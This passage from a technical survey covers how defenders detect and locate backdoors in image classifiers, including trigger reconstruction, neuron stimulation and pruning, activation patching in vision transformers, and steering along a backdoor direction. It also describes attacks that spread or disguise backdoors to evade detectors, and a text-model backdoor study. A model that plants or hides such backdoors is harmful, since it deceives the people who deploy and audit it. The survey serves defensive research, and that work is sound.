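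UNICORN minimises $\ell(c, f(x'))$ over the two networks, the mask and the pattern. The second network must restore the original image from the first network's output, the mask may cover no more than about 10% of the new space, and the triggered image must look similar to the original. UNICORN also combines a small set of activations from a triggered image with the remaining activations of a different clean image, and requires the model to classify the result as the target class.

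UNICORN's reconstructed triggers worked on 95.6% of test images on average, across eight attacks and nine network designs. In one network design, Neural Cleanse's patterns worked on 61.9% of images for a warp backdoor and 55.8% for the colour-reducing BPP trigger, while UNICORN's worked on more than 99% for both. The difference was much smaller for ordinary patches, where Neural Cleanse reached 92.4% and UNICORN 99.6%. UNICORN can therefore imitate filters, warps and colour reduction as well as the triggers that a pixel search can imitate.

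As with pixel searches, a trigger that works may not be the planted one. A separate detection test partly addresses this by including clean networks. UNICORN classified 97.5% of networks correctly for colour filters and 92.5% for warps, with one false alarm among 20 clean networks. Neural Cleanse classified 52.5% and 67.5% correctly.

Removing the activation constraint cut the average success rate from 94.25% to 64.56%. Removing a constraint can't make the best possible solution worse, but the search had only ten clean images per class, and the researchers measured success on other images. Without the constraint, the search may have settled on changes that suited the images it had but worked less well on the others.

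### Separating features and disturbing all the neurons

FeatureRE and UNICORN still have to run a search for each possible target. BTI-DBF avoids this by first splitting the network's features into ordinary ones and suspected backdoor ones. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BAN*, give the objective, which in slightly different notation is to choose the mask *m* that minimises

$$\ell\big(y,\ c(m*g(x))\big) - \ell\big(y,\ c((1-m)*g(x))\big)$$

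Here *y* is the correct label, *g* computes the features just before the output, and *c* is the classification layer. The classifier should be right when given the features that *m* keeps and wrong when given those it removes. BTI-DBF then trains a generator to alter images so that the ordinary features barely change and the suspected backdoor features change as much as possible. The generator's patterns can depend on the image, so it isn't limited to a fixed patch.

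Xu and colleagues found that this method can miss BadNets patches, which pixel searches find most easily. They attribute this to the mask growing until it keeps every feature. The first loss is then as low as the full network can make it, and the second loss has nothing left to measure. This outcome doesn't seem inevitable, because a mask that removed features that strongly indicate a wrong class would score even lower. But if a patch backdoor leaves no prominent features of that kind, little draws the search away from the full mask.

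Their own method, BAN, adds a penalty $\lambda \sum m_i$ on the size of the mask. It also disturbs all the network's neurons at once. A neuron adds up its weighted inputs and a bias. BAN multiplies the weights by 1 + δ and the bias by 1 + ξ, and chooses these small changes to do as much damage as possible:

$$\max_{\delta,\, \xi\, \le\, \epsilon} \sum_{x} \ell\big(y,\ f_{\delta,\xi}(x)\big)$$

The limit ε keeps the changes small. The resulting mistakes spread over many classes in a clean network but concentrate in the target class in a backdoored one, because training has built a shortcut to that class and activating it is the easiest way to cause mistakes. The noise alone gave quite different results from different random starts, so BAN also removes the features that the mask marks as ordinary. This strengthens the effect in backdoored networks and leaves clean ones almost unaffected.

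BAN detected about 10% more backdoors than BTI-DBF on average and ran 1.37 times as fast on CIFAR-10. It should detect warping triggers and triggers that vary from image to image, which a pixel search misses, and still detect patches. It can also detect backdoors that shift each class to the next one, if the defender examines the model's mistakes class by class. However, its detection step identifies a suspected target without showing what the trigger looks like. BAN also changes weights rather than activations, so it isn't strictly an internal intervention, although multiplying a neuron's weights has much the same effect as stimulating the neuron.

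### Removing the neurons to test what the backdoor needs

Stimulation can show that activating a neuron is enough to produce the target label, but not that the backdoor depends on that neuron. A defender can test for this dependence by pruning the neuron (setting its output to zero) and running the network on a triggered image.

Pruning a single neuron may reveal very little. In the networks that Liu and colleagues scanned with ABS, the average number of compromised neurons ranged from 2 to 8, depending on the network and data, and the search could find a working trigger from any one of them. If those neurons can substitute for each other, the backdoor will still work after one is pruned. Fine-pruning, an early defence, removes many neurons that seem redundant, but this can also quickly reduce accuracy on clean images, in which case the test no longer isolates the backdoor.

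The choice of neurons also depends on the reconstructed trigger. In the TrojanNN network from the Neural Cleanse experiments, pruning the neurons that responded to the reconstructed trigger disabled that trigger but left the planted one working. FeatureRE did much better in a related test by reversing the sign of the activations that its mask marks. Across three datasets, this cut the planted triggers' average success rate from 96.76% to 0.26%.

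Reversing the sign is harsher than pruning, but the clean accuracy is evidence that it didn't work just by preventing the network from ever choosing the target class. Each class makes up a tenth of the images in CIFAR-10, so suppressing one would have lowered clean accuracy by close to ten percentage points. The actual drop was at most 0.2 points. The marked activations were therefore necessary for the backdoor and mostly unnecessary for ordinary images of the target class.

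### How much these tests depend on clean images and single neurons

ABS needs the fewest clean images. When its developers replaced all of them with images reconstructed from the network, the triggers it found still scored at least 80% in 20 of 23 backdoored networks. FeatureRE's accuracy fell sharply with fewer than ten correctly labelled images per class. Ten per class is easy to collect for traffic signs, but a network with all 1,000 ImageNet classes would need 10,000 images. Wang and colleagues suggest defenders can gather such images from the internet.

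The assumption that a backdoor sits in one or a few neurons is harder to check in advance. ABS requires one neuron to be enough. In the comparison with FeatureRE, it detected 18 of 20 networks with patches, 11 of 20 with warps and only 3 of 20 with Input-Aware triggers. The warp result fits Nguyen and Tran's suggestion that WaNet doesn't create a few dominant backdoor neurons, though ABS may also have missed warps because its pixel search can't produce them. FeatureRE and UNICORN make a weaker assumption, since their masks can select a group of activations.

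An attacker who knows about a test can try to spread the backdoor out or disguise it. ABS tested this by training networks to keep activations similar with and without the trigger. It still found every backdoor, but it had to examine 40 candidate neurons instead of 10, and the researchers stopped once clean accuracy had dropped by more than 3 points. A similar attack reduced FeatureRE's detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, but it also lowered the network's clean accuracy from 94.3% to 87.4%. Against Ex-Ray, the strongest usable attack caused false alarms on 65% of clean networks and lowered the backdoored network's accuracy from 89% to 82%. These drops in accuracy would make the networks less attractive to a buyer. But the people who built each defence also designed the attack on it, and a determined attacker might find one that reduces accuracy less.

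A mask over neurons, even a large one, assumes that the trigger's feature lines up with individual neurons. UNICORN's theory allows the feature to lie along any direction in activation space, but its search still uses such a mask. Suppose a trigger shifts the activations of a 100-neuron layer by a distance of 10. A mask over five neurons captures the whole shift if it is confined to those five. If the shift is spread evenly across the layer, each neuron moves by 1, and any five capture a distance of only √5, or about 2.2. A small mask therefore misses most of the evenly spread shift, even though the trigger may be just as strong.

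Functions such as ReLU act on each unit of a convolutional network separately, which gives some reason to expect features to line up with units. In a vision transformer, each block reads from the residual stream and adds to it through weighted sums, so a feature can lie along any mixture of units. Karayalçin and colleagues therefore argued in 2026 that searching for a set of backdoor neurons is less principled in transformers. They also point out that such searches usually examine only the final features and ignore earlier layers. ABS, FeatureRE and UNICORN were developed and tested on convolutional networks, so their results don't show whether the approach works on transformers. Karayalçin and colleagues report that defences in general lose much of their effectiveness on vision transformers.

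Researchers disagree about how far single neurons can be interpreted in convolutional networks too. The same 2026 paper cites early studies that found neurons with recognisable roles in convolutional vision models. It also cites later work that found additional curve detectors in the convolutional network InceptionV1 using sparse autoencoders, which re-express activations as combinations of a few learned features. A large model may represent more features than it has dimensions, in which case not every feature can have its own neuron. These findings are compatible if some features occupy single neurons and others are spread over many. A trigger could be represented either way, and a defender can't tell which from the network's interpretable neurons.

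## Locating the decisive image patches by activation patching

In a vision transformer, a defender can replace a token's entire activation instead of searching for individual backdoor neurons. Each patch token starts out as one square of the image, so if replacing a token changes the label, the defender also learns which part of the image to inspect.

This is a use of activation patching, which copies activations from one forward pass into another and measures how the output changes. ("Patching" here means overwriting activations and has nothing to do with image patches or patch triggers.)

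### Inserting and removing activations

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models, and it carries over easily to images. Suppose a researcher has two photographs of the same stop sign, one with a sticker that makes the network label it "speed limit". The researcher runs the network on the stickered photograph and saves its activations. They then run it on the plain photograph, replace one token's activations with the saved ones, and let the rest of the network compute as usual. If the label changes to "speed limit", that token's activations were enough to trigger the backdoor.

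Copying the token's activations in the other direction, from the run on the plain photograph into the run on the stickered one, tests whether the backdoor needs them. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results for the same network.

Both tests are more selective than setting a token's activations to zero, which also destroys any information the token holds about the lighting or the red paint. The two photographs differ only in the sticker, so copying activations between them changes only what the sticker affected.

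A defender with a suspect image doesn't have the plain photograph, which makes this version of the test a tool for researchers.

### How CAAP scores each square

*Causal Attribution via Activation Patching* (Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) introduced CAAP, which produces an attribution map for a vision transformer. It uses a blank image instead of a matched photograph.

CAAP first runs the network on the image *x* and on a blank image $x_0$, which is white by default, and stores every token at every layer. It then takes one square *p* of the image, together with its eight neighbours, and calls this 3 × 3 block *S*(*p*). Next it repeats the blank run, but in roughly the first two thirds of the layers it gives the tokens in the block the values they had for the real image:

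$$h^*_l[S(p)] = h_l(x)[S(p)], \qquad h^*_l[\text{elsewhere}] = h_l(x_0)[\text{elsewhere}]$$

Here $h_l$ stands for the patch tokens at layer *l*. CAAP doesn't copy the [CLS] token. The network computes it from this mixture, so [CLS] collects information from nine squares of the real image and from blank squares everywhere else. After the last copied layer, the nine tokens update normally again. The score of square *p* is the network's final probability for the class in question, and the map consists of all the squares' scores.

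In a network with 12 layers, CAAP copies activations in the first eight. An image cut into a 14 by 14 grid needs 196 of these mixed runs, one for each square. To save time, Izadi and colleagues do them all in one pass by adding a separate [CLS] token for each square. They restrict attention so that each added token attends to the real image inside its own block and the blank image elsewhere, but never to another [CLS] token. The whole map then takes one ordinary pass and one pass with the extra tokens.

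CAAP copies tokens from a run on the full picture, so they include information from the surrounding image. By the middle layers, for example, the token for a dog's ear has gathered information from the rest of the head. Pasting the pixels of one block onto a blank picture would be simpler, but the network would then process the block without its surroundings. Izadi and colleagues stop copying at two thirds of the depth because attention changes in the later layers. In the early and middle layers, a token mostly takes in information from other squares of the same object. Later it takes in more from the background, so it carries less information about its own location.

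### Results on ordinary images

Izadi and colleagues compared CAAP with ten other attribution methods on 500 ImageNet photographs, using two tests. The deletion test replaces the highest-scoring pixels first and tracks how fast the probability of the class falls. The insertion test starts from a blurred picture and restores the highest-scoring pixels first. A good map gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score, and the researchers combine them by subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score.

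The table gives this combined score for four large transformers. ViT-CX builds its maps from groups of patch tokens, and Libra IxG+ corrects distortions in a transformer's gradients.

| Method | ViT-L/16 | CLIP-L/14 | DINOv2-L/14 | DeiT3-L/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 21.4 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 30.4 |
| ViT-CX | 22.8 | 19.4 | 28.5 | 20.4 |
| Libra IxG+ | 19.2 | 31.0 | 14.2 | 35.8 |
| Pasting pixels onto a blank | 13.9 | 31.5 | 29.6 | 31.2 |
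| CAAP | 30.8 | 41.5 | 37.0 | 33.3 |

CAAP led on three of the four models. On DeiT3 it had the best deletion score, but Libra IxG+ scored higher on insertion (69.5 to 64.8) and overall. On ImageNet-Hard, a set of difficult photographs, CAAP scored 20.3, behind the 23.1 of RISE, which averages the network's responses over random pixel masks.

The pixel-pasting row is the most useful for comparing internal and pixel methods, because it repeats CAAP's procedure without the internal activations. Izadi and colleagues print lower combined scores for this row (10.6, 14.9, 19.6 and 22.2), but these don't match their own insertion and deletion scores, so the table above uses the correct differences between the two. Even with these corrected scores, working on activations did better on all four networks, by about 17 points on ViT-L/16 but only 2 on DeiT3.

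The researchers also checked whether the highest point of each map fell on the object. For CAAP, it did in 73% of images on ViT-L/16, 74% on CLIP and 83% on DeiT3, compared with 50%, 56% and 70% for Grad-CAM. On DINOv2, CAAP's rate was only 41%, slightly lower than Grad-CAM's and 11 points lower than the rate for pasting pixels.

CAAP's advantage nearly disappeared on convolutional networks. On the combined score, it beat a method that just deletes each block of pixels and measures how the class score changes by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

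### From objects to triggers

Izadi and colleagues tested CAAP only on ordinary classifiers. Nobody appears to have published a test of it, or of any other square-by-square activation patching, on a backdoored image model. Ex-Ray copies activations between images in backdoored networks, but it selects them by channel rather than by image location. The idea that CAAP would find triggers is therefore inferred from how well it finds objects.

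The inference is fairly plausible for a sticker. Suppose a transformer labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, and the defender makes a CAAP map for "speed limit". The sticker was strong enough to override the stop sign, so its tokens should easily raise the score when the rest of the picture is blank. Blocks without the sticker might score 0.02 and blocks with it 0.9. A sticker that fits inside one square belongs to nine overlapping blocks, so it would appear on the map as a bright area three squares wide, or 48 pixels in a model with 16-pixel squares. That is wider than one cell of a typical Grad-CAM map.

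Activation patching would also mark the digits on a real speed-limit sign, so the defender would still have to test the marked region on other images, as SentiNet does.

The map for a distributed trigger is harder to predict. Karayalçin and colleagues think a transformer can detect the small traces of attacks such as WaNet and BPP in each token separately. If so, many blocks might raise the target class's score by themselves, and the map would be bright nearly everywhere. If the network instead needs to add up traces from many tokens, no single block would raise the score much, and the map would be dark.

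The nearest precedent is a study of text models, *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, in which Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) applied activation patching to three language models with a known backdoor. A sequence of three Latin words makes these models switch from English to French or German. For comparison, the researchers wrote ten fake triggers for each language, also in Latin and of the same length. They copied activations from runs with the real trigger into runs with a fake one and found that information about the trigger formed early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the layers. For images, the equivalent control would be a harmless sticker of the same size in the same place, which would separate the response to the trigger from the response to any sticker.

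Lasnier and colleagues also ranked the models' attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, by how much copying each head's output helped to switch the language. They did this once with the trigger and once with ordinary French or German text. The two top-ten lists overlapped far more than chance would predict. With the 8-billion-parameter model and the German trigger, six of the ten heads were the same. The backdoor seems to work largely through parts that the model already uses for choosing a language, so it could be hard to find by looking for unusual components. Activation patching doesn't depend on the components being unusual, but the researchers already knew the trigger. Whether image backdoors also reuse ordinary parts is an open question.

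### When the trigger has two parts

Inserting and removing activations can lead to opposite conclusions when more than one square matters. Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with logic gates. Suppose a backdoor uses sticker A in the top left corner and sticker B in the bottom right. The network gives the target class a probability of 98% when the backdoor is active and 1% when it isn't.

| Input | Either sticker is enough | Both stickers are needed |
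|---|---|---|
| Image with A and B | 98% | 98% |
| The same image without A | 98% | 1% |
| The same image without B | 98% | 1% |
| Blank image | 1% | 1% |
| Blank image with A inserted | 98% | 1% |
| Blank image with B inserted | 98% | 1% |

If either sticker is enough to trigger the backdoor, a defender who deletes squares one at a time would conclude that neither matters, because the other sticker still works. Inserting each one into a blank image reveals both. If the backdoor needs both stickers, the defender can find them by deletion but not by inserting them one at a time. Researchers have planted backdoors of both types. The Neural Cleanse experiments included a network in which any of nine white squares led to the same target, and Kumari and colleagues trained a network that responded only to two patches together.

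When the backdoor needs both stickers, copying activations can work better than pasting pixels, but only at some layers. Suppose the network has 12 layers, A's token reads from B's token in layer 5, and [CLS] reads the combined result from A's token in layer 9. Up to layer 4, A's token holds information only about A. If the defender copies it into the blank run at layer 4, it reads from a blank square in layer 5 and does not trigger the backdoor. From layer 5 onwards, A's token also holds information about B, so copying it at layer 6 triggers the backdoor even though sticker B is absent from the blank run. CAAP copies activations through layer 8, so it would also succeed.

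The resulting map would still be incomplete. If information flows only from B to A, B's token contains no information about A, so CAAP would mark A and miss B. If the information from the two stickers is combined only in [CLS], no patch token contains both pieces, and inserting a single token fails at every layer. The defender could insert two squares at a time, but 196 squares make 19,110 pairs to test.

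Backup components can cause a milder version of the same problem. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study of language models in which other components compensated for about 70% of the effect of a removed component. The removed component therefore looked less important than it was, though the remaining 30% of an effect is usually still visible.

The choice of output measure can also hide a square that supplies part of what activates a backdoor. CAAP measures the probability of the class, which the network calculates from raw scores called logits. Adding 2 to the target's logit raises a probability of 0.1% to only 0.7%, but one of 30% to 76%. Half of a trigger could therefore appear to have no effect in a blank image, where the target's probability starts out low. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference between two logits, such as those for "speed limit" and "stop", which would rise by 2 in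 both cases. However, this difference also rises if the copying just damages the network and lowers the logit for "stop".

### Choosing the neutral image

Izadi and colleagues tried black, white, average-coloured, noisy and blurred-noise blanks, and found little difference on ImageNet. The choice of blank may matter more for triggers. A white square is one of the most common triggers in backdoor research, and white is CAAP's default blank. If a white sticker fills one square of the grid, its token enters the first layer identical to the blank's token, and later differs only because of information from the rest of the picture. A white blank also has white pixels in the corner where the attacker puts the sticker, so it might set off the backdoor by itself and give every block a high score. Repeating the map with a black or noisy blank should expose either problem.

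A defender could fill in zeros or average activations instead of activations from a blank image. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that both take the network too far from activations it could really produce. The blank image's activations at least come from running the network on an image.

### Choosing the layers

Copying activations up to two thirds of the network's depth worked well for objects in ImageNet photographs, but the right depth depends on when and where the network moves the relevant information. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, tracked this movement in a 12-layer vision transformer they had trained to count black shapes on a grid. One experiment used an image with two shapes, A and B, and a copy without B.

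Copying the tokens for B into the one-shape run changed the answer from 1 to 2, but only in early layers. In the middle layers, copying the token for A also changed the answer to 2, even though A was present in both images, so A's token evidently contained information about the rest of the picture by then. In the last layers, only copying [CLS] made a difference. The same general pattern appeared in 20 pairs of images.

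The two images differed only at B, but a map made from the middle layers would have marked A and missed B. A defender could be misled in the same way. In a backdoored transformer, a token on an ordinary part of the stop sign might already contain information about the sticker when the defender copies it, and would then look like part of the trigger.

The best depth may also vary by trigger. Karayalçin and colleagues found that information about WaNet, SSBA and BPP triggers reached [CLS] in earlier layers than information about fixed patches and blended patterns, so one cutoff probably won't suit all triggers.

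### Information that the network holds but doesn't use

Huang and Chang also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the count from a single token. In the middle layers, the probes predicted the count poorly from tokens on the shapes, yet copying those tokens could change the network's answer. In the last layers, the probes predicted the count from the same tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying them no longer had any effect. Probes on the [CLS] token also exceeded 90% accuracy in the middle layers, well before the layers where copying it made any difference.

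Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing new information into [CLS] in the middle layers, which would overwrite whatever the researcher puts there. By the last layers, the shape tokens hold the right count, but attention no longer passes it on. They call this account preliminary, and it rests on one small model and artificial pictures. But the mismatch is clear, and it affects anyone looking for a backdoor. A probe that detects a sticker in a token shows that the token contains that information, but not that the network uses the token to choose the target class. The probe may also detect very little in a token that the network does use.

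### Removing a cue layer by layer

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure how long a network's answer still depends on the place where a visual cue entered. They take an image *x* and a matching image without the cue, such as a bird with and without a water background. At each layer they replace the activations at the cue's location with those from the image without the cue, and let the network finish. If *z* is the logit of the class the network originally chose, the withdrawability at layer *l* is

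$$W_l = \frac{z(\text{with cue}) - z(\text{cue replaced at layer } l)}{z(\text{with cue}) - z(\text{without cue})}$$

Suppose the logit is 12 with the cue and 4 without it, so the cue adds 8. If replacing the cue's activations at layer 3 lowers the logit to 5, withdrawability is 7/8, and nearly all of the cue's effect is gone. If replacing them at layer 10 lowers it only to 11, withdrawability is 1/8, and most of the effect has moved to other locations.

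Wang and Lu also measure locality, the share of the total difference between the two runs that is still at the cue's location. Locality fell first. For some layers after that, information about the cue had spread out, but replacing the activations at the original location still undid most of the cue's effect. Then withdrawability also dropped and stayed low, a stage they call lock-in. This happened in both convolutional networks and transformers.

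The cues in these experiments were unplanted shortcuts that a network might learn from its data, such as backgrounds. If a planted sticker behaves similarly, a defender who replaces its tokens after lock-in will see no change and may wrongly rule out that part of the image. The researchers also kept only cues whose removal from the image lowered the class score, which would exclude both stickers when either one is enough.

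Wang and Lu used the measurement to build a repair method. One small network selects a layer before lock-in, and another uses the surrounding tokens to reconstruct what the tokens at the cue's location would have been without the cue. The method needs no cue-free image when in use, but the user has to mark the cue first. It could therefore help disable a known sticker but not find an unknown one.

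### Mixed states that no image would produce

A run that combines the activations of nine tokens from a street scene with those of 187 from a white page puts the model in a state that no photograph would produce. Izadi and colleagues acknowledge this but say that it did no harm in practice. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, warns that copied activations may be incompatible with their new context.

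The detector BAN works because slightly disturbing all of a backdoored network's neurons causes mistakes that concentrate in the target class. An unnatural mixture of tokens might push the network towards that class in the same way, whether or not the copied block contains the trigger. The defender can check by copying blocks from clean images into the same blank run. If those also raise the target class's score, a bright area on the original map is weak evidence of where the trigger is, although the bias towards one class would be suspicious. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise recommends copying unrelated activations as a control, and combining insertion with removal.

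### The gradient approximation

Running the network again for every token and layer takes a long time in a large model. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients:

$$\text{estimated effect} = (a_{\text{source}} - a_{\text{destination}}) \cdot \nabla_a M$$

Here *a* is the activation that the researcher would have copied, and *M* is the output measure. The gradient comes from the destination run, which would have received the copy. Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough for all locations together.

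Attribution patching assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate as at the starting point. Suppose a unit outputs 0 until its input *a* exceeds 6, and *a* − 6 after that. The trigger raises *a* from 0 to 10, so actually copying the activation raises the output by 4. But the gradient at *a* = 0 is zero, so attribution patching estimates no effect. A backdoor that stays inactive until the trigger is strong enough could easily behave this way.

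Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared the estimates with real activation patching in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They changed the instructions, for example from "left" to "right", and intervened in the part of each model that generates movements. The estimates agreed closely with the real effects in GR00T N1.7, with a correlation of 0.946, but there was no significant correlation in π0.5 (*r* = 0.089). The estimates were worst for reversed directions, where they were close to zero in several layers although the real effects were strongly negative. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that a threshold or saturation may be responsible.

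These experiments changed words, not pictures, so they don't give an error rate for trigger maps. They show that the approximation can fail completely in one model and work well in a similar one, and a defender can find out which only by actually copying some activations. There is little need for the approximation when mapping a single image, since CAAP's extra [CLS] tokens test every square in one additional pass.

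## A single direction that carries the trigger in vision transformers

Activation patching copies everything a token holds, so it can identify a square of the image without showing what in that token matters. Karayalçin and colleagues examined the tokens' contents, asking whether a trigger's effect on a vision transformer lies along one direction in the residual stream, the running sum that each block reads and adds to. If so, one vector should be enough to switch the backdoor on in clean images and off in triggered ones.

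The researchers used ViT-B/16 networks from the BackdoorBench collection, so their own training choices could not influence the results. The networks classified CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (100 classes) or Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), and the poisoning rates were 1%, 5% and 10%. The attacks were BadNets, TrojanNN, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, BPP and Input-Aware, though not every attack was available for every dataset.

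### Computing the direction

The researchers take clean images $x_i$, add the trigger to make copies $x'_i$, and run both through the network. At layer *l*, the backdoor direction is the average difference between the two sets of activations:

$$r_l = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(a_l(x'_i) - a_l(x_i)\big)$$

Suppose a token holds only two numbers, and three clean images give (1, 5), (4, 2) and (1, 1). Their triggered copies give (4, 8), (6, 7) and (5, 5). The differences are (3, 3), (2, 5) and (4, 4), which average to *r* = (3, 4). Anything a clean image shares with its triggered copy, such as the red paint of a stop sign, cancels when we subtract. Averaging then cancels much of the variation in the trigger's effect between images.

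Karayalçin and colleagues computed one version of the direction from the [CLS] token alone and another from all the tokens joined into one vector. The second version has a separate set of numbers for each token, and a standard ViT-B/16 has 197 tokens.

### Adding, subtracting and removing it

A consistent difference between triggered and clean images is only a correlation, so the researchers tested for a causal effect with activation steering, which adds a vector to the activations during a forward pass. They added *r* to the activations of clean images at one layer and counted how many images changed to the target class. They also subtracted *r* from the activations of triggered images and counted how many returned to their original label, a measure called recovered accuracy.

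They also removed the direction from the weights. Let *W* be a matrix that writes a block's output into the residual stream, and let $\hat{r}$ be the direction scaled to length 1. The edited matrix is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W$$

For *r* = (3, 4), the length is 5 and $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8). Take a small example of *W*:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \hat{r}\hat{r}^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1.2 & 1.8 \\ 1.6 & 2.4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.8 \\ -0.6 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

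For the input (1, 1), the original matrix writes (3, 4), which lies along the trigger's direction, so the edited matrix writes (0, 0). For the input (1, 0), the original writes (2, 1) and the edited matrix writes (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat{r}$ because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. In this two-dimensional example, the edit leaves only one dimension to write in, but the residual stream of ViT-B/16 has 768 dimensions, so 767 remain.

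Karayalçin and colleagues edited the embedding layer and the output matrices of every attention layer and MLP so that no block could write along the direction. Subtracting *r* is a weaker intervention because it removes a fixed amount at one layer, and later blocks may add the signal back.

The table gives averages for the 33 networks whose attack success rate was at least 90% to begin with.

| Dataset | Networks | ASR, triggered images | ASR, clean images with *r* added to [CLS] | ASR, clean images with *r* added to all tokens | ASR after removal | Clean accuracy before and after removal |
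|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 97.6% | 59.3% | 96.5% | 0.3% | 95.4%, 93.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 13 | 96.9% | 62.1% | 87.5% | 15.9% | 78.6%, 78.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 8 | 99.0% | 89.0% | 99.5% | 1.3% | 70.7%, 70.4% |
| All | 33 | 97.7% | 67.6% | 93.7% | 6.7% | 82.8%, 82.0% |

Switching the backdoor off by subtraction worked less well. Subtracting the direction from [CLS] brought accuracy back to 21.3%, and subtracting it from all tokens brought it back to 53.8%. Removing the direction from the weights raised accuracy to 64.7%, still below the clean accuracy of 82.0%, partly because the trigger also distorts the image. The researchers did not tune the steering strength or steer at several layers at once, so better steering results may be possible.

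The 93.7% for all tokens overstates the evidence for a single direction, because that vector can push each of the 197 positions a different way. Removal is a stricter test because its formula uses one direction the size of a single token. Removal clearly failed only for the Blended attack on CIFAR-100, where the attack success rate in one network fell only from 99.5% to 53.9%. It worked for Blended on CIFAR-10, so the Blended pattern alone doesn't explain the failure.

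### Whether removal also damages the target class

An edit that stopped the network from ever choosing the target class would also bring the attack success rate to zero. On CIFAR-100, this would barely affect clean accuracy, because each class makes up only 1% of the test images. The appendix lists each network's recall, apparently the share of clean target-class images that it labels correctly. In the CIFAR-100 network with a TrojanNN trigger and 5% poisoning, recall fell from 90% to 0%. It fell from 75% to 14% for WaNet and from 73% to 38% for BPP. In these networks, the direction seems to carry the target class as well as the trigger.

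Removing the direction did much less damage in other networks. On Tiny ImageNet with 10% poisoning, it cut TrojanNN's attack success rate from 99.8% to 0.8%, while recall for the target class fell only from 92% to 88%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points on average, far less than if the networks had stopped recognizing a whole class. Removing the direction therefore often disables the backdoor while largely preserving ordinary recognition of the target class, but a repaired network still needs to be tested on that class specifically.

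*Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) uses the same kind of mean difference and describes it as a shift from the region of clean images into a backdoor region. Other triggers might still reach that region after a defence has disabled the original one, so testing only the original trigger is also not enough. The direction is specific to a model and a trigger, so a researcher can recompute it after a repair to see what has changed.

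### The layers where the direction works

Karayalçin and colleagues steered at one layer at a time, which let them see when information about the trigger reached [CLS]. Adding the [CLS] direction in the early layers did almost nothing, but deeper in the network the attack success rate rose sharply within two or three layers.

The rise came earlier for WaNet, SSBA and BPP than for BadNets, TrojanNN and Blended. The researchers attribute this to the faint traces that a warp or reduced colours leave in every token. Detecting a sticker or a blended picture of Hello Kitty depends on position, since the picture has an ear in one square and a bow in another. Blended covers the whole image but behaves like a patch here, so the timing of the rise depends on whether the trigger is a fixed picture, not just on how much of the image it covers.

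Steering all the tokens gave nearly the opposite result. For the fixed pictures, it worked from the earliest layers because the vector could add the right part of the picture at each position. For WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, steering in early layers succeeded less often than the trigger itself. A warp, for example, can shift an edge slightly to the right, which may darken a pixel in one photograph and brighten it in another, so the average difference is small even though every image has changed. The average becomes useful only after the network has turned these different changes into a common signal.

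The pattern was similar across datasets and poisoning rates. For SSBA, the rise came at layer 6 on CIFAR-10 and layer 5 on the other two datasets. The researchers also tested BadNets and WaNet on two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S. Swin-S has no [CLS] token, so they used the average of its tokens instead. BadNets again responded to all-token steering from the early layers and to [CLS] steering only near the last layers, while WaNet responded to [CLS] steering from the middle layers.

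Results from the last layers are harder to interpret because subtracting the direction there may stop the network from predicting the target class even if the trigger's signal is still present in other tokens.

### Adversarial examples along the same direction

Earlier studies of convolutional networks had found that backdoored networks tend to classify adversarial examples as the backdoor's target class. Karayalçin and colleagues tested this on transformers with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes all the pixels in small steps to increase the network's error, while keeping each pixel within a fixed distance of its original value, here 8 out of 255 brightness levels.

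On CIFAR-100 with 10% poisoning, the BPP network classified 1,327 of 3,200 altered images (41%) as the target class. The WaNet network did so for about 4% and the Blended network for 0.2%. With 100 classes, an even spread would put about 1% in each. The target was not always the most common wrong answer, so a defender can't reliably identify it by picking the most common one.

For each altered image, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the change in the [CLS] token and the backdoor direction. At layer 6 of the same BPP network, the average was 0.80 for images that moved to the target class and 0.23 for the others. The averages were 0.68 and −0.13 in the WaNet network, and 0.05 and 0.06 in the BadNets network. PGD evidently activated the WaNet and BPP backdoors without their original triggers. It could change each pixel by at most 8 levels, which is enough to imitate a faint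 trigger but too little to draw a sticker like the one BadNets uses.

PGD could also turn a backdoor off, returning about a fifth to a half of triggered images to their original class, depending on the network. In the later layers, the activations moved against the backdoor direction, with a cosine similarity often below −0.5, even for images that ended up in a class other than the original. Earlier work found that triggered images need more PGD steps than clean ones before their label changes. The extra steps may be needed to reverse the trigger's signal.

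For WaNet and BPP, a defender might therefore be able to use adversarial examples to approximate the direction without having the trigger. The defender would have to compute an average change for each possible target, then test whether each change acts as a backdoor. Karayalçin and colleagues leave automatic ways of finding the direction to future work.

### A score computed from the weights alone

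The same paper includes a detection method that needs neither the trigger nor any images. The last layer of a transformer has a vector $c_i$ for each class *i*, and the class scores higher the more the final [CLS] token points along it. In a clean network, early blocks are still processing edges and textures, so they should write little directly along any class's vector. A backdoor may create a shortcut that writes the target class's vector much earlier.

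The method multiplies each class vector by the output matrices of the first few layers, takes the absolute values, and adds up those above a threshold *t*. This gives every class a score $s_i$. It then compares the highest score with the second highest:

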